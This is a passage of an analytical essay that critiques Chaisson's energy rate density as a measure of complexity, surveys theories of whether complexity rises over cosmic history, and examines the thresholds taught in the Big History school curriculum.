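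Chaisson defends Φm by arguing that it reflects what a system does as well as how it is built, and that balancing a moving bicycle is a complicated task. Solis answers that most of a cyclist's energy goes into moving the large leg muscles and very little into balance. Someone who pedals an exercise bike just as hard uses about as much energy without needing to balance. Playing the violin and sewing require great precision but take little energy because they use small muscles.

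Chaisson applies the same defense to machines, including vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. He sees no reason why they should be less complex than we are, and invites doubters to try "cleaning a carpet with your brain". A 1,000-watt vacuum cleaner that weighs 5 kilograms has a Φm of 2 million, about 13 times the brain's. But a machine can be better than a brain at one job without being more intricate, just as a hammer is better at driving nails.

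Chaisson thinks that structure and function probably multiply to produce a system's Φm, but that separating their contributions is "likely impossible currently". This makes his claim very hard to test, because if something with a simple structure has a high Φm, he can always attribute that to its function. He also accepts that a computer has no energy rate density when it is switched off, although its circuits are still intact. So Φm depends on what a thing is doing at the time, and it can fall to zero without any loss of organization.

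*Cosmic Evolution* also uses fuels to try to show a link between energy and structure alone. Dried hay, softwood, hardwood and coal give off increasing amounts of heat per gram when they burn, and Chaisson takes this as a sign of increasingly ordered structure. Solis points out that natural gas gives off about twice as much heat per gram as anthracite, a hard coal. But natural gas is disordered and mostly methane, whose molecule has only five atoms.

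The fuel comparison uses heat per gram, the amount of energy a fuel can release, which differs from energy rate density because it leaves out time. Φm measures how fast energy is flowing per gram, so a lump of coal in a cellar has a Φm of practically zero.

### Where a system ends

Calculating Φm requires deciding which mass and which energy belong to the system. The table shows how much this decision matters. The values on the left are Chaisson's, and those on the right come from an equally simple calculation with a different choice.

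| System | Chaisson's choice | Φm (erg/s/g) | Another choice | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Computer | Pentium II chip | 100,000,000,000 | A whole laptop | 280,000 |
| Earth | Lower atmosphere and top 30 meters of ocean | 75 | The whole planet | 0.0002 |
| Society | Human bodies only | 500,000 | Bodies and all human-made things | 170 |
| Plants | Sunlight stored as sugar | 900 | Half the sunlight that falls on them | 450,000 |
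| iPhone 4 | Power while charging | 300,000 | Daily average, with one charge a day | 17,000 |

The chip's value comes from *Cosmic Evolution*, where Chaisson concludes that such chips are more complex than human brains. A Pentium II drew roughly 30 watts, so a value of 100 billion implies a mass of about 3 milligrams. The whole piece of silicon weighs far more, so this mass presumably covers only the thin layer that holds the circuits. For the brain, Chaisson counts the entire organ, including blood vessels and supporting cells, so a whole laptop is a fairer comparison.

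The choice matters just as much for society. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that all human-made things, mostly buildings and roads, weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. That is about 150 tonnes for each person alive, and next to it the weight of human bodies hardly matters. Using Chaisson's figure of 19 terawatts for the world's energy use:

1.9 × 10²⁰ erg/s ÷ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ g ≈ 170 erg/s/g

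Society then ranks below plants instead of above brains. Someone might prefer to count the machines that use the energy but leave out buildings and roads. If each person's share of vehicles, boilers and other machines weighed 200 kilograms, society's value would be about 100,000, the same as Chaisson's value for early farmers. (The farmers' value has a similar problem, since he includes the work of their draft animals but not the animals' weight.)

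Chaisson leaves buildings out of a city's mass, comparing them with the soil around an ant colony. This comparison does not settle whether buildings should count, because his average for plants includes the wood in tree trunks. Most of that wood is dead tissue that holds the tree up, much as concrete holds up a building.

For plants, the result depends more on which energy is counted than on which mass. Chaisson counts only the 0.1 percent of sunlight that plants store as sugar. For the atmosphere and ocean, he counts all the sunlight they absorb, nearly all of which heats air and water and keeps them moving. If plants absorb half the sunlight that falls on them, counting all of that absorbed energy gives them a value of 450,000, three times the brain's. Much of that energy evaporates water from the leaves, which helps draw water up from the roots, so it is relevant to how a plant works.

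Each of Chaisson's choices is defensible. He leaves out the Earth's interior, for example, because sunlight doesn't flow through it. But other choices are equally defensible, and they can move society from above brains to below plants in the ranking, or plants from below reptiles to above brains. A ranking that changes this much cannot settle which of these things is more complex.

### Energy used and work done

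Solis also objects that Chaisson's values are for total energy rather than free energy, as Chaisson admits. An efficient system can therefore look simpler than a wasteful one. Chaisson again answers that only the general trend matters. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) puts car engines at about 25 percent efficiency and estimates that society wastes about two-thirds of the energy it uses. Correcting for waste on this scale would not close the gap between stars and animals, but it could easily reverse closer comparisons, such as between a laptop and a brain.

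Measuring free energy properly would not solve the problem, though, because free energy is energy that can do work, whether or not it does. Nearly all the electricity that enters an inefficient light bulb is free energy, even though most of it leaves as heat. Solis describes free energy as the part that goes into maintaining a system and keeping it running, which is closer to what engineers call useful work. To measure useful work, we would have to decide what each system is for, which we can do easily for a light bulb but not at all for a galaxy.

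A 60-watt filament bulb weighs about 30 grams, so its Φm is about 20 million, not far below Chaisson's value for the 747. By his figures, only about 5 percent of the electricity becomes light. An LED bulb gives the same light from about 9 watts, so if it weighed the same, its Φm would be 3 million. The filament bulb's Φm is almost seven times as high, even though it is little more than a hot wire in glass, while the LED bulb contains semiconductors and a control circuit.

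Computers have the same problem on a larger scale. If a computer performs η operations for each joule of energy, then

operations per second per gram = Φm × η

Φm can stand in for computing ability only if computing efficiency stays the same, and efficiency has improved enormously. By Chaisson's figures, the iPhone 4 is about 100 times as fast as a decades-old Cray supercomputer but has about the same Φm. He also suggests that rising Φm may underlie Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year and a half to two years. But from the Cray-1 of the 1970s to his MacBook, Φm fell slightly, from 320,000 to 280,000 ergs per second per gram, while transistor counts rose more than a thousandfold.

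AI hardware shows how wide the gap has become. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server rack that the company introduced in 2024, holds 72 AI chips, draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.36 tonnes. This gives

120,000 W ÷ 1,360 kg ≈ 88 W/kg, or about 880,000 erg/s/g

That is about three times the MacBook's value, slightly less than Chaisson's value for a car, and somewhat less than twice the minimum of 500,000 he gives for Titan, a leading supercomputer of the early 2010s.

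Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists chips of this kind at about 1 kilowatt each, with a peak of about 4 trillion operations per joule. The rack can therefore reach about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, compared with about 160 million for the Cray-1. That makes the rack nearly two billion times as fast, although its individual operations are less precise. Its Φm is less than three times as high.

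The human brain is the most awkward case because it does so much computing with so little power. Sharma estimates that it performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second on 20 watts, though published estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Sharma assumes that AI hardware in actual use performs about a trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, a machine would need 10,000 watts to match the brain. If it also weighed the same as a brain, its Φm would be about 74 million, close to Chaisson's value for an F-35 fighter. The machine would do the same computing as the brain but score about 500 times higher, purely because it used more energy.

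Engines are different because they are built to deliver power. More power per gram makes an aircraft engine better, so a rising Φm does track progress there. Computers and light bulbs consume power, and engineers try to reduce how much they use.

### What other measures count

Other measures of complexity also have problems. Description length is the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce an object in full detail. A gas needs a much longer program than a perfect crystal, because its molecules follow no pattern and have to be listed one by one, while the crystal can be produced by repeating one pattern. Objects can therefore score high on this measure just by being disordered or large. Disorder alone does not produce a high score on Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is the computing time needed to produce an object from its shortest description.

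Another approach is to count levels of organization, such as molecules, cells, organs and organisms. A third is to count kinds of parts, as some biologists do with cell types. Chaisson objects that such measures are hard to quantify, and he is right. Both also depend on what one counts as a level or a part. But they fit the ordinary idea of complexity more closely than energy flow does, since that idea is of many different parts interacting in organized ways.

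The table shows which of two things each measure would probably rank higher. The Φm column uses Chaisson's values, while the other columns are based on general reasoning rather than measurement.

| Comparison | Φm | Description length | Levels of organization | Kinds of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Azotobacter* or an oak tree | *Azotobacter* | Oak | Oak | Oak |
| The Sun or the Milky Way | Sun | Milky Way | Milky Way | Milky Way |
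| A human brain or the whole body | Brain | Body | Body | Body |
| The Sun or a person | Person | Sun | Person | Person |
| A Boeing 747 or a person | 747 | 747 | Person | Depends on what counts as a part |

Description length ranks the 747 higher only because the aircraft is so much bigger, and it ranks the Sun above a person for the same reason. Energy rate density (Φm) gives a better ranking of the Sun and the person, but Chaisson chose it partly because it ranks living things above stars.

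*An Economy Viewed as a Far-from-Equilibrium System* uses description length to analyze economies and describes Chaisson's account as close to its own. But the agreement is about energy's role in keeping systems ordered, not about whether a larger energy flow per gram means greater complexity.

Solis doubts that any single number can measure complexity, at least in living things, because they become complex in different ways. One lineage evolves flight, another echolocation, and another the ability to live on less energy. If so, whether a bat is more complex than an oak may depend on what one wants to compare.

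## Whether complexity rises over cosmic history

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of complexity, people who say that complexity has risen since the Big Bang could mean four different things:

- **The maximum has risen.** The most complex thing in existence is more complex than it used to be.
- **The average has risen.** A typical thing is more complex than it used to be.
- **Lineages tend to rise.** A line of descent, such as a family of animals, is more likely to gain complexity than to lose it.
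- **The rise will continue.** Things more complex than any that exist now will appear in the future.

Complexity can rise in one sense without rising in others. The most complex things can become more complex while average complexity falls, just as a city's tallest building can get taller while thousands of new bungalows lower the average height.

### What Chaisson's graph can support

Chaisson's graph of energy rate density (Φm) rises steeply over 14 billion years. He describes it as a plot of "representative systems" at the approximate dates when they emerged, so each kind of system appears only once. Bacteria and dwarf stars still exist in enormous numbers but are not plotted again at the present day, so the graph does not show the average Φm. It also does not trace lineages, because plants do not descend from planets or planets from galaxies. It leaves out declines, such as the steep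 fall in the Sun's Φm when fusion stops.

The graph could at most support the claim that the maximum has risen, and even that depends on which examples represent each kind. Some bacteria alive today use energy faster per gram than a car does, and bacteria appeared billions of years before animals. Nobody knows how fast ancient bacteria used energy, but if some used it as fast as these do, the highest Φm among living things came early and has hardly risen since.

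The average energy rate density (Φm) of the universe has probably gone down. Simon Driver and colleagues measured the energy output of more than 200,000 galaxies and reported in 2015 that a typical region of the universe now produces about half as much energy as it did two billion years ago, because fewer new stars are forming. A region that expands with the universe keeps about the same amount of matter, so its average Φm has also roughly halved. Over the same period, Chaisson's curve rises from single cells to fighter jets. Humanity makes no visible difference to the average, since the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as all of human society uses.

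The choice of cases also makes the rise look more orderly than it was. Gregg Henriques and Tyler Volk pointed out in the Journal of Big History in 2023 that a history running from the Big Bang to the present follows only the path that leads to us. In a 2024 special issue of the same journal, the editors report a similar criticism by Lowell Gustafson, who notes that most systems die out, get stuck or become simpler again. Similarly, a world chess champion's rating will have climbed for years, but this does not show that chess players generally improve.

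### A random walk from a simple start

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that maximum complexity can rise even if nothing pushes it upward. Life began close to the lowest complexity that a living thing can have, so random change could only spread it toward greater complexity. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter without heading for it, because the wall blocks the other way.

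A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose 64 lineages all start at level 1, the minimum. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
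| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

After six steps, the maximum has risen from 1 to 7 and the average from 1 to 2.5, although no lineage above the minimum was more likely to go up than down. Level 1 is still the most common, just as bacteria are still the most common living things. The one lineage at level 7 must have moved up at every step. A historian who traced only its ancestry would find an unbroken rise and might well conclude that something was driving it.

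If the 64 lineages start at level 10 instead, far from the minimum, they spread out evenly in both directions and the average stays at 10. So one way to test for a real tendency is to compare ancestors with descendants in groups that are already well above the minimum. The biologist Daniel McShea did this in the 1990s for mammal backbones, measuring complexity by how much the vertebrae differ from one another, and found no overall tendency to increase. But Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills found in 2008 that crustaceans had evolved more specialized sets of limbs in many separate lineages, and that increases outnumbered decreases. Other lineages have clearly become simpler, such as tapeworms, which lost the gut their ancestors had.

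Gould's argument shows that a rising maximum, or even a rising average, is not enough evidence that evolution has an upward drive, though it does not rule one out. The same caution applies to the whole universe, which began as a nearly uniform hot gas with little structure to lose.

### Variety by default

McShea later went further than Gould. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued that complexity tends to increase in every lineage unless something prevents it. By complexity they mean only how many kinds of parts an organism has, or how much its parts differ. One of their examples is a new picket fence, whose pickets all look the same at first but come to differ through separate accidents alone, as one gets chipped, another gets stained and a third begins to rot.

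Suppose two body segments both start at 100 units long, and each independently grows or shrinks by one unit per generation with equal probability. The expected square of the difference between them grows by 2 each generation, so after t generations they typically differ by about √(2t) units. That is 10 units after 50 generations and 20 after 200. The segments tend to become less alike even though neither tends to get longer.

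In Gould's model, a lineage far from the minimum complexity is as likely to lose complexity as to gain it, while in McShea and Brandon's model a gain is more likely. Some evidence supports McShea and Brandon. Leonore Fleming and McShea reported in 2013 that visible mutations in laboratory fruit flies more often increased the differences among parts than reduced them. But natural selection removes many mutations, including most that leave a fly lopsided, so a bias among mutations does not necessarily produce a trend in evolution.

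That exception makes the law hard to test. If the parts of an organism stay alike, McShea and Brandon can say that selection or some physical constraint kept them from diverging. They can fairly compare this to Newton's first law, since physicists blame friction when a sliding book stops. But physicists can measure friction separately, while biologists can seldom measure selection that acted millions of years ago. The law also covers only variety among parts, whether or not it is useful, so a rotting fence is more complex than a new one by this standard.

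### The law of increasing functional information

A more ambitious proposal concerns things that work rather than things that merely vary, and it extends beyond life. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, proposed a new law of nature about "functional information". This quantity measures how rare it is for a system's parts to be arranged in a way that performs some function at least as well as a given standard:

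I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here Eₓ is how well an arrangement performs function x, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform it at least that well. For example, RNA has four kinds of unit, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strands that are 10 units long. If 1,024 of them bind to a certain molecule strongly enough, the fraction is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. It is 20 bits if only one strand does so, and zero if they all do.

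The biologist Jack Szostak introduced the idea of functional information in 2003, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex*. He repeatedly selected the RNA strands that bound best to a target and mutated them slightly, and their functional information rose towards the theoretical maximum. In 2007 he and the mineralogist Robert Hazen, who also helped propose the law, got a similar result with computer programs evolved to carry out calculations. The rise sometimes came in sudden jumps.

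According to the law, functional information will increase in any system that can take many different forms if those forms undergo selection for some function. Wong and colleagues count lasting as a function, so the law can also apply to things that are not alive. For example, about 20 minerals condensed around ancient stars, while mineralogists have identified more than 5,900 on Earth. Stars that began as mostly hydrogen and helium have produced more than 100 elements. Wong and colleagues identify three sources of selection: some arrangements are stable, some processes keep themselves going, and some systems gain an advantage by producing new functions.

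The law is conditional, so it does not imply that complexity must rise everywhere or forever. Wong and colleagues point out that a star stops making elements when it explodes, and that almost no new minerals form when a planet freezes. They add that pressure for a shorter genome can make an organism lose some functions even as its functional information for the selected function increases. A parasite could therefore become simpler in most respects without violating the law.

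Part of the law is true by definition. If selection raises the standard of performance while the set of possible arrangements stays the same, the fraction that meets the standard cannot grow, so functional information cannot fall. Functional information can also rise without any change in the arrangements that work. If four times as many RNA strands became possible and none of the new ones worked, the figure in the example would rise from 10 bits to 12, although the same 1,024 strands would work. The scientific question is how widely this kind of selection operates outside biology.

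Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that she saw no objective way to test the law. Hazen accepts that nobody can calculate functional information for most objects, or even for a single living cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose motions are too complicated to calculate exactly but can be approximated well enough to steer spacecraft through it. But astronomers can check an approximate orbit by observing the asteroid's position. To estimate a cell's functional information, someone would need to know how many other arrangements of its parts would work equally well, and no observation gives that number. Stuart Kauffman, a complexity theorist, still welcomed the proposal because he thinks it makes such questions legitimate.

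Wong and colleagues suggest one test of the law, on Saturn's moon Titan. If the law applies there, acetylene on the surface may have formed graphene, a form of carbon that stores hydrogen and could help renew the methane in Titan's atmosphere. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for graphene, but finding it would only weakly support the law, since ordinary chemistry might produce it whether or not it helped the atmosphere last.

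Later papers have mostly adopted or reinterpreted the law rather than tested it. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) argues that the law follows from a more general theory of computation. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* presents it as a counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* applies it to changes inside the body, and warns that the word "function" can mislead there.

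Wong and colleagues say that their proposal is consistent with Chaisson's finding that Φm has risen, but that an account based only on energy is incomplete. Living things gather information about their surroundings and use it to find new sources of energy, which stars cannot do.

### Counting milestones and building ladders

Big historians have tried to measure the trend without using either energy or functional information. Andrey Korotayev, in the same 2024 issue of the Journal of Big History, counts how often major new stages appear. For life and human history he uses two lists of milestones that other researchers had drawn up independently, one by Modis and one by the physicist Alexander Panov. The lists run from early life to modern technology. If y is the number of milestones per year and t is the date, Modis's list fits the curve

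y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

almost perfectly. Panov's list gives nearly the same curve, with 2027 in place of 2029. Each time the number of years left before that date halves, milestones come twice as often.

Taken literally, the formula predicts infinitely many milestones per year by 2029. Korotayev doesn't expect this. He compares the formula with the same kind of curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in a 1960 paper. That curve reaches infinity on November 13, 2026, but population growth began to diverge from it in the early 1970s and has slowed since then.

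The close fit is less impressive than it looks. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis's list has ten milestones and Panov's has seven. Korotayev admits that the two barely match, but he takes their shared curve as a sign of a real pattern. The same curve appears whenever a list becomes steadily more crowded towards the present, and people are likely to draw up such a list anyway because they know and care more about recent events. The method also treats every milestone as an equal gain in complexity, although nobody has measured those gains.

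Korotayev finds the opposite pattern after the Big Bang, when new stages came tiny fractions of a second apart at first and billions of years apart later. A curve in which the rate falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed fits this with an R² of 0.999996, where 1 would be perfect. As he acknowledges, the method guarantees such a result. If three stages begin 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 seconds after the Big Bang, the last gap is 999,000 seconds, almost all the time elapsed. The rate is one divided by the gap, so it must be close to one divided by the time elapsed, whatever the stages are.

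Nick Nielsen, also writing in the Journal of Big History, gives up on a single measure and proposes a "complexity ladder", modeled on the way astronomers measure distance. They use the apparent shift of nearby stars as the Earth orbits the Sun, then pulsating stars for greater distances and exploding stars for still greater ones. The ranges overlap, so each method can calibrate the next. Nielsen would count kinds of particles, then elements, minerals, species, brain cells and cities.

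Nielsen proposes a program but gives no measurements. The comparison with astronomy is also weak in one respect, because astronomers' methods all measure distance, so astronomers can check whether two methods give the same distance to a star. Minerals and species overlap in time, and living things have helped to create many minerals, but these links don't show how many minerals equal one species in complexity. Nielsen accepts that the known stages have an order but no measured intervals between them. If so, a ladder could show that complexity has risen, but not by how much or whether the rise is speeding up.

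### S-curves and slowing growth

Chaisson reports that Φm for many kinds of system follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off, like the number of microbes in a dish as they run out of food. He treats the overall curve as the sum of many S-curves, so it keeps rising as long as new kinds of system take over from old ones. Past S-curves don't guarantee another, so the rise may not continue, and Chaisson says that evolution is not a predictive science.

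He also insists that leveling off is not decline. If growth slows from 5 percent a year to 1 percent, the total is still increasing. But he qualifies his claim that Φm does not fall with "at least not for surviving systems", and counting only survivors can make decline look rarer than it is.

Modis thinks the overall growth of complexity is already slowing. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to milestones from 13 sources, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that complexity was then growing about as fast as it ever would. Since his S-curve is symmetrical, he also inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life. This inference is very hard to reconcile with astronomy, because the smallest stars can shine for trillions of years. The early part of an S-curve also looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so data from before the slowdown are of little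 use for predicting when it will come.

Korotayev agrees that the acceleration has ended and dates the change to the early 1970s. His best evidence is population growth, which has certainly slowed. He also cites research on slowing technological and economic growth, but most of it appeared between 1999 and 2020, too early to cover recent advances in AI.

### Coffee, cream and the end of the stars

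Physics gives a clearer answer over much longer periods. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) studied what happens when cream mixes with coffee. Entropy increases the whole time, but the cup is easy to describe both at the start, when the cream sits on top of the coffee, and at the end, when the liquid is a uniform brown. In between, it is full of swirls and tendrils that take much longer to describe.

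They simulated this on a square grid in which each cell held either coffee or cream. At every step, the program swapped two neighboring cells with different contents. To estimate entropy, they saved the grid as a file, compressed it and measured its size. Random patterns compress badly, so the compressed file grew as the liquids mixed. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by averaging each cell with its neighbors, which removes random detail and leaves the large shapes. They then sorted the averaged cells into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and compressed the result.

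The file for the full grid kept growing until the liquids had mixed, while the file for the blurred grid grew and then shrank. On larger grids, the peak in complexity was higher and came later.

A second simulation shows how easily a measure can indicate complexity that isn't there. In it, the particles of cream moved independently and could share a cell. Aaronson and colleagues proved that the blurred picture must then stay simple, but their first measurements still showed complexity rising and falling, because cells near the border between two categories flickered from one to the other. When they used seven categories and corrected for the flicker, most of the apparent complexity disappeared, while in the original simulation it remained. Even in the original simulation, the result is not a proof, because there might be a shorter description than the compressed file. The result also depends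 on how much the researchers chose to blur the picture.

The cup is a closed system, and as far as anyone knows, the universe is too. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that the universe follows the same pattern, from a smooth hot plasma, through an age of galaxies, stars and planets, to a thin and nearly uniform scattering of particles. The Earth, however, is an open system, so things here can keep becoming more complex while sunlight arrives and heat escapes into space. But the Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in roughly a billion years it will probably make the Earth too hot for most life.

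Elsewhere the rise could last far longer. The astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin estimated in 1997 that the last ordinary stars will burn out after about 100 trillion years, or about 7,000 times the present age of the universe. A civilization might survive beyond that by drawing energy from black holes, but these evaporate too. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that they will finish evaporating in about 10¹⁰⁰ years, leaving no differences to drive a flow of energy.

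## Big History's thresholds and what the curriculum teaches

David Christian's thresholds present rising complexity as a story that a teacher can cover in a school year. Chaisson's numbers give some quantitative support, but students mainly learn the story itself, in which new things keep appearing that are more complex than what came before.

### From an audio course to middle schools

Bain credits the term "thresholds" to Christian's 2004 book *Maps of Time*. But Spier (2022), in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History*, says that they do not appear in that book and traces them to an audio version that Christian recorded, probably in early 2008, for The Great Courses, a publisher of recorded lectures. Bill Gates reportedly listened to it while exercising at home and decided to fund a version for schools. Christian introduced their joint Big History Project on March 2, 2011,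 in a TED talk that told the history of the universe in 18 minutes, organized around eight thresholds.

Spier taught Big History in Amsterdam and had worked closely with Christian since 1995. About six weeks before the talk, he emailed his objections to the thresholds. He says that he got no reply and that the project stopped consulting him.

The historian Ian Hesketh wrote in Aeon in 2021 that Big History had become well established, with courses at universities in Australia, Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. The Big History course for schools is now part of OER Project, which offers free online courses to teachers. Comb (2026) reports in *A look ahead* that OER Project supports more than 100,000 educators worldwide across all its courses. Comb also announced that the original Big History course would stay online only until July 28, 2026. OER Project describes the current version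 as built especially for middle school, but also recommends it for the first years of high school.

There is little evidence about what students learn, and the most detailed comes from OER Project itself. Phillips and Oster, in *Summary of OER Project Research 2020/21 School Year*, count just over 2,200 American schools that actively used its courses that year. They surveyed 165 teachers who used the courses and about 150 social studies teachers who used other materials. Of the OER Project teachers, 73 percent would "definitely" recommend their course to a student, compared with 45 percent of the others. But they were slightly less likely to be satisfied with their course (93 percent versus 96) and about as likely to think it prepared students for later study (88 percent versus 89).

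These answers are teachers' opinions, and teachers who chose a course are likely to think well of it. The pandemic had also disrupted the two groups to different degrees. Phillips and Oster assessed students' writing as well, and OER Project reports significant improvement over the year. Big History students at schools with many low-income families improved more than those at other schools. This is encouraging, but the comparison is between groups of Big History students, and most students write better after a year of school whatever they study.

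The education nonprofit Digital Promise studied a sister course in 2022–23, in *Evaluation of World History Project*. It found that the course gave students more opportunities to learn one skill, recognizing continuity and change over time, but that it had problems with usability and student engagement. We can't tell from either evaluation whether thresholds teach history better than another structure would, or whether students come away believing that complex things are better.

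### Eight thresholds and the pattern behind them

The dates in the table are approximate.

| | Threshold | When | Where |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Big Bang | 13.8 billion years ago | The whole universe |
| 2 | The first stars | 13.6 billion years ago | Throughout the universe |
| 3 | Heavier chemical elements | Soon after the first stars | Throughout the universe |
| 4 | The Sun, the Earth and the other planets | 4.6 billion years ago | One planetary system |
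| 5 | Life | Nearly 4 billion years ago | The Earth |
| 6 | Humans and collective learning | At least 200,000 years ago | The Earth |
| 7 | Agriculture | About 12,000 years ago | The Earth |
| 8 | The modern world and fossil fuels | The last 250 years | The Earth |

Christian explains each threshold in the same way. Certain ingredients come together under "Goldilocks conditions", which are just right for them to combine, and the result has properties that the ingredients did not have. Spier proposed the idea of these conditions in a 2005 article, and Christian credited him with it.

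Stars show the pattern at its best. The ingredients for the first stars were hydrogen, helium and gravity, along with slight differences in density from place to place. Gravity pulled gas towards the denser places, while the pressure of the gas pushed outwards. Gravity wins only if a cloud has enough mass, and the mass it needs (M) depends on the temperature of the gas (T) and its density (ρ):

M ∝ √(T³ / ρ)

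At the same density, gas at 200 kelvin needs about 90 times as much mass to collapse as gas at 10 kelvin. As a cloud collapses, its center heats up until, at roughly 10 million kelvin, hydrogen starts to fuse into helium and the energy from fusion halts the collapse. An object with less than about 8 percent of the Sun's mass never gets hot enough at its center for lasting hydrogen fusion, and it slowly cools.

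A star has properties that its gas cloud lacked. It shines for millions or billions of years, develops layers and makes new chemical elements. Those elements then become ingredients for planets, and planets for life, so each threshold helps to make later ones possible. (Bain's article for students places the gas clouds that formed the first stars a few billion years after the Big Bang. This is far too late, since astronomers have seen whole galaxies from less than 300 million years after it.)

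The pattern explains much less about the origin of life than about stars. Physicists can state in advance which conditions a star needs to form, then check them. The usual ingredients for life are carbon-based chemicals, a source of energy and liquid water. But nobody knows which further conditions turned them into a living cell, and Bain tells students that this is still a mystery. If astronomers found a lifeless planet with all the known ingredients, a teacher could always say that the conditions were not quite right.

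Spier makes a similar point. He accepts that "threshold" is a good word for the temperature and pressure at which stars make heavier elements. But he sees no comparable level that had to be reached before humans or agriculture could appear, and he thinks chance played a considerable part in both. The Big Bang fits the pattern worst, since nobody knows what ingredients or conditions came before it.

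### The ninth threshold

Christian ends the course with a lesson about the future, where he suggests that the next threshold is already under way. He tells students that the Earth is becoming a "conscious planet", and compares it to a person who decides to lift an arm without thinking about the millions of cells involved. Most changes on Earth, such as tides and the erosion of mountains, happen without anyone planning them. But human decisions now shape some of the biggest changes, as if billions of people formed a single organism.

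The ninth threshold follows the same pattern as the others. Its ingredients are a planet full of life and one species powerful enough to change it deliberately. The Goldilocks conditions are that members of this species can share their knowledge and work together on a planetary scale.

Christian gives a mixed account of what humans have done with their power. People have invented plastics and stainless steel, but also nuclear weapons, and they are changing the climate in dangerous ways. He asks students whether to keep emitting greenhouse gases or "reverse course and build a better future for our descendants". He thinks people have a good chance of avoiding disaster because they learn quickly and are getting better at working together. He says this isn't certain, but he believes the ninth threshold will turn out well for today's children and their children.

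The comparison with a person has an important weakness. Humanity has nothing that decides for everyone in the way a person's brain can decide to lift an arm. Global warming, for example, is the unplanned result of billions of separate decisions to heat a house or drive to work. Governments have occasionally acted together on a global problem, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Such cases show that people can make decisions for the whole planet, but the lesson gives little idea of how they could do so routinely.

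Christian's 2018 book *Origin Story* has a different ninth threshold, "a future sustainable world order", followed by a question mark. A sustainable society might well use less energy. If people halved their energy use from Chaisson's figure of about 2,600 watts each, society's energy rate density would fall from about 500,000 erg/s/g to about 250,000. By that measure, the world would have become less complex, even if the course had encouraged students to hope for this change.

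### Whether the lessons treat complexity as progress

Neither Christian's lesson nor Bain's article tells students that more complex things are better, or warns them against thinking so, and some of the language encourages that conclusion. In his TED talk, Christian called each stage of rising complexity "magical". He also asked how the universe makes complexity and answered, "With great difficulty." Spier objects that the universe doesn't make anything, and that complexity arose by itself except where animals, including humans, created it. The wording matters because people admire things that are difficult to make, and if complexity sounds like an achievement, they can easily assume that more of it is good.

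Christian is more careful when he explains why he chose these eight thresholds. He writes that they are among the "most important and interesting", at least for human beings who live on the Earth. He is describing what matters to his audience, and the last three thresholds might be minor ones for bacteria.

Christian also leaves open whether crossing a threshold is good. A conscious planet could manage the Earth "for the good—or ill—of future generations", and he asks whether its emergence will be good news for humans and for many other species. Students could not sensibly consider that question if "more complex" simply meant "better". Christian is also unlikely to see history as steady progress, since he writes in *What is Big History?* that modern people may come to appreciate their ancestors more for having kept a much more stable relationship with the rest of life for thousands of years.

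Christian describes one kind of gain without reservation, which is that collective learning lets later generations know more than earlier ones. But he distinguishes having knowledge from using it well, and gives the example of the atomic bomb, which he asks students to consider as a possible mistake.

The bridge premise in the ninth lesson's argument for sustainability is that we should care about our descendants and other species, so the argument does not depend on the value of complexity. Most students will accept that premise, and they could do so without knowing anything about the Big Bang. The history helps by explaining how one species became able to alter the climate.

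Towards the end of the lesson, Christian suggests that if no other planet has become conscious, events on Earth have "cosmological significance". This gives students a flattering view of humanity's place, but being unique doesn't by itself make Earth valuable, since it would also be unique if it were the only planet with nuclear weapons.

The eight thresholds would also look odd as a list of gains in value, because they go straight from the first cells to humans and skip the appearance of animals with minds. In the Journal of Big History, Gregg Henriques and Tyler Volk regard this as a serious gap and propose treating the animal mind as a new realm alongside matter, life and human culture. They are concerned with how evolution works rather than with ethics, but many people think the first creature able to feel pain marked one of the most important changes in history.

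### Spier's case for dropping the thresholds

Spier wants Big History to abandon the thresholds. His first complaint is that nobody has said what qualifies as one. The list omits many increases in complexity, such as those that occurred when living things began to capture sunlight and when they moved onto land. He also asks why the control of fire and the spread of computer networks do not count. Christian calls the emergence of states a "mini threshold", but Spier sees no rule that separates a mini threshold from a full one.

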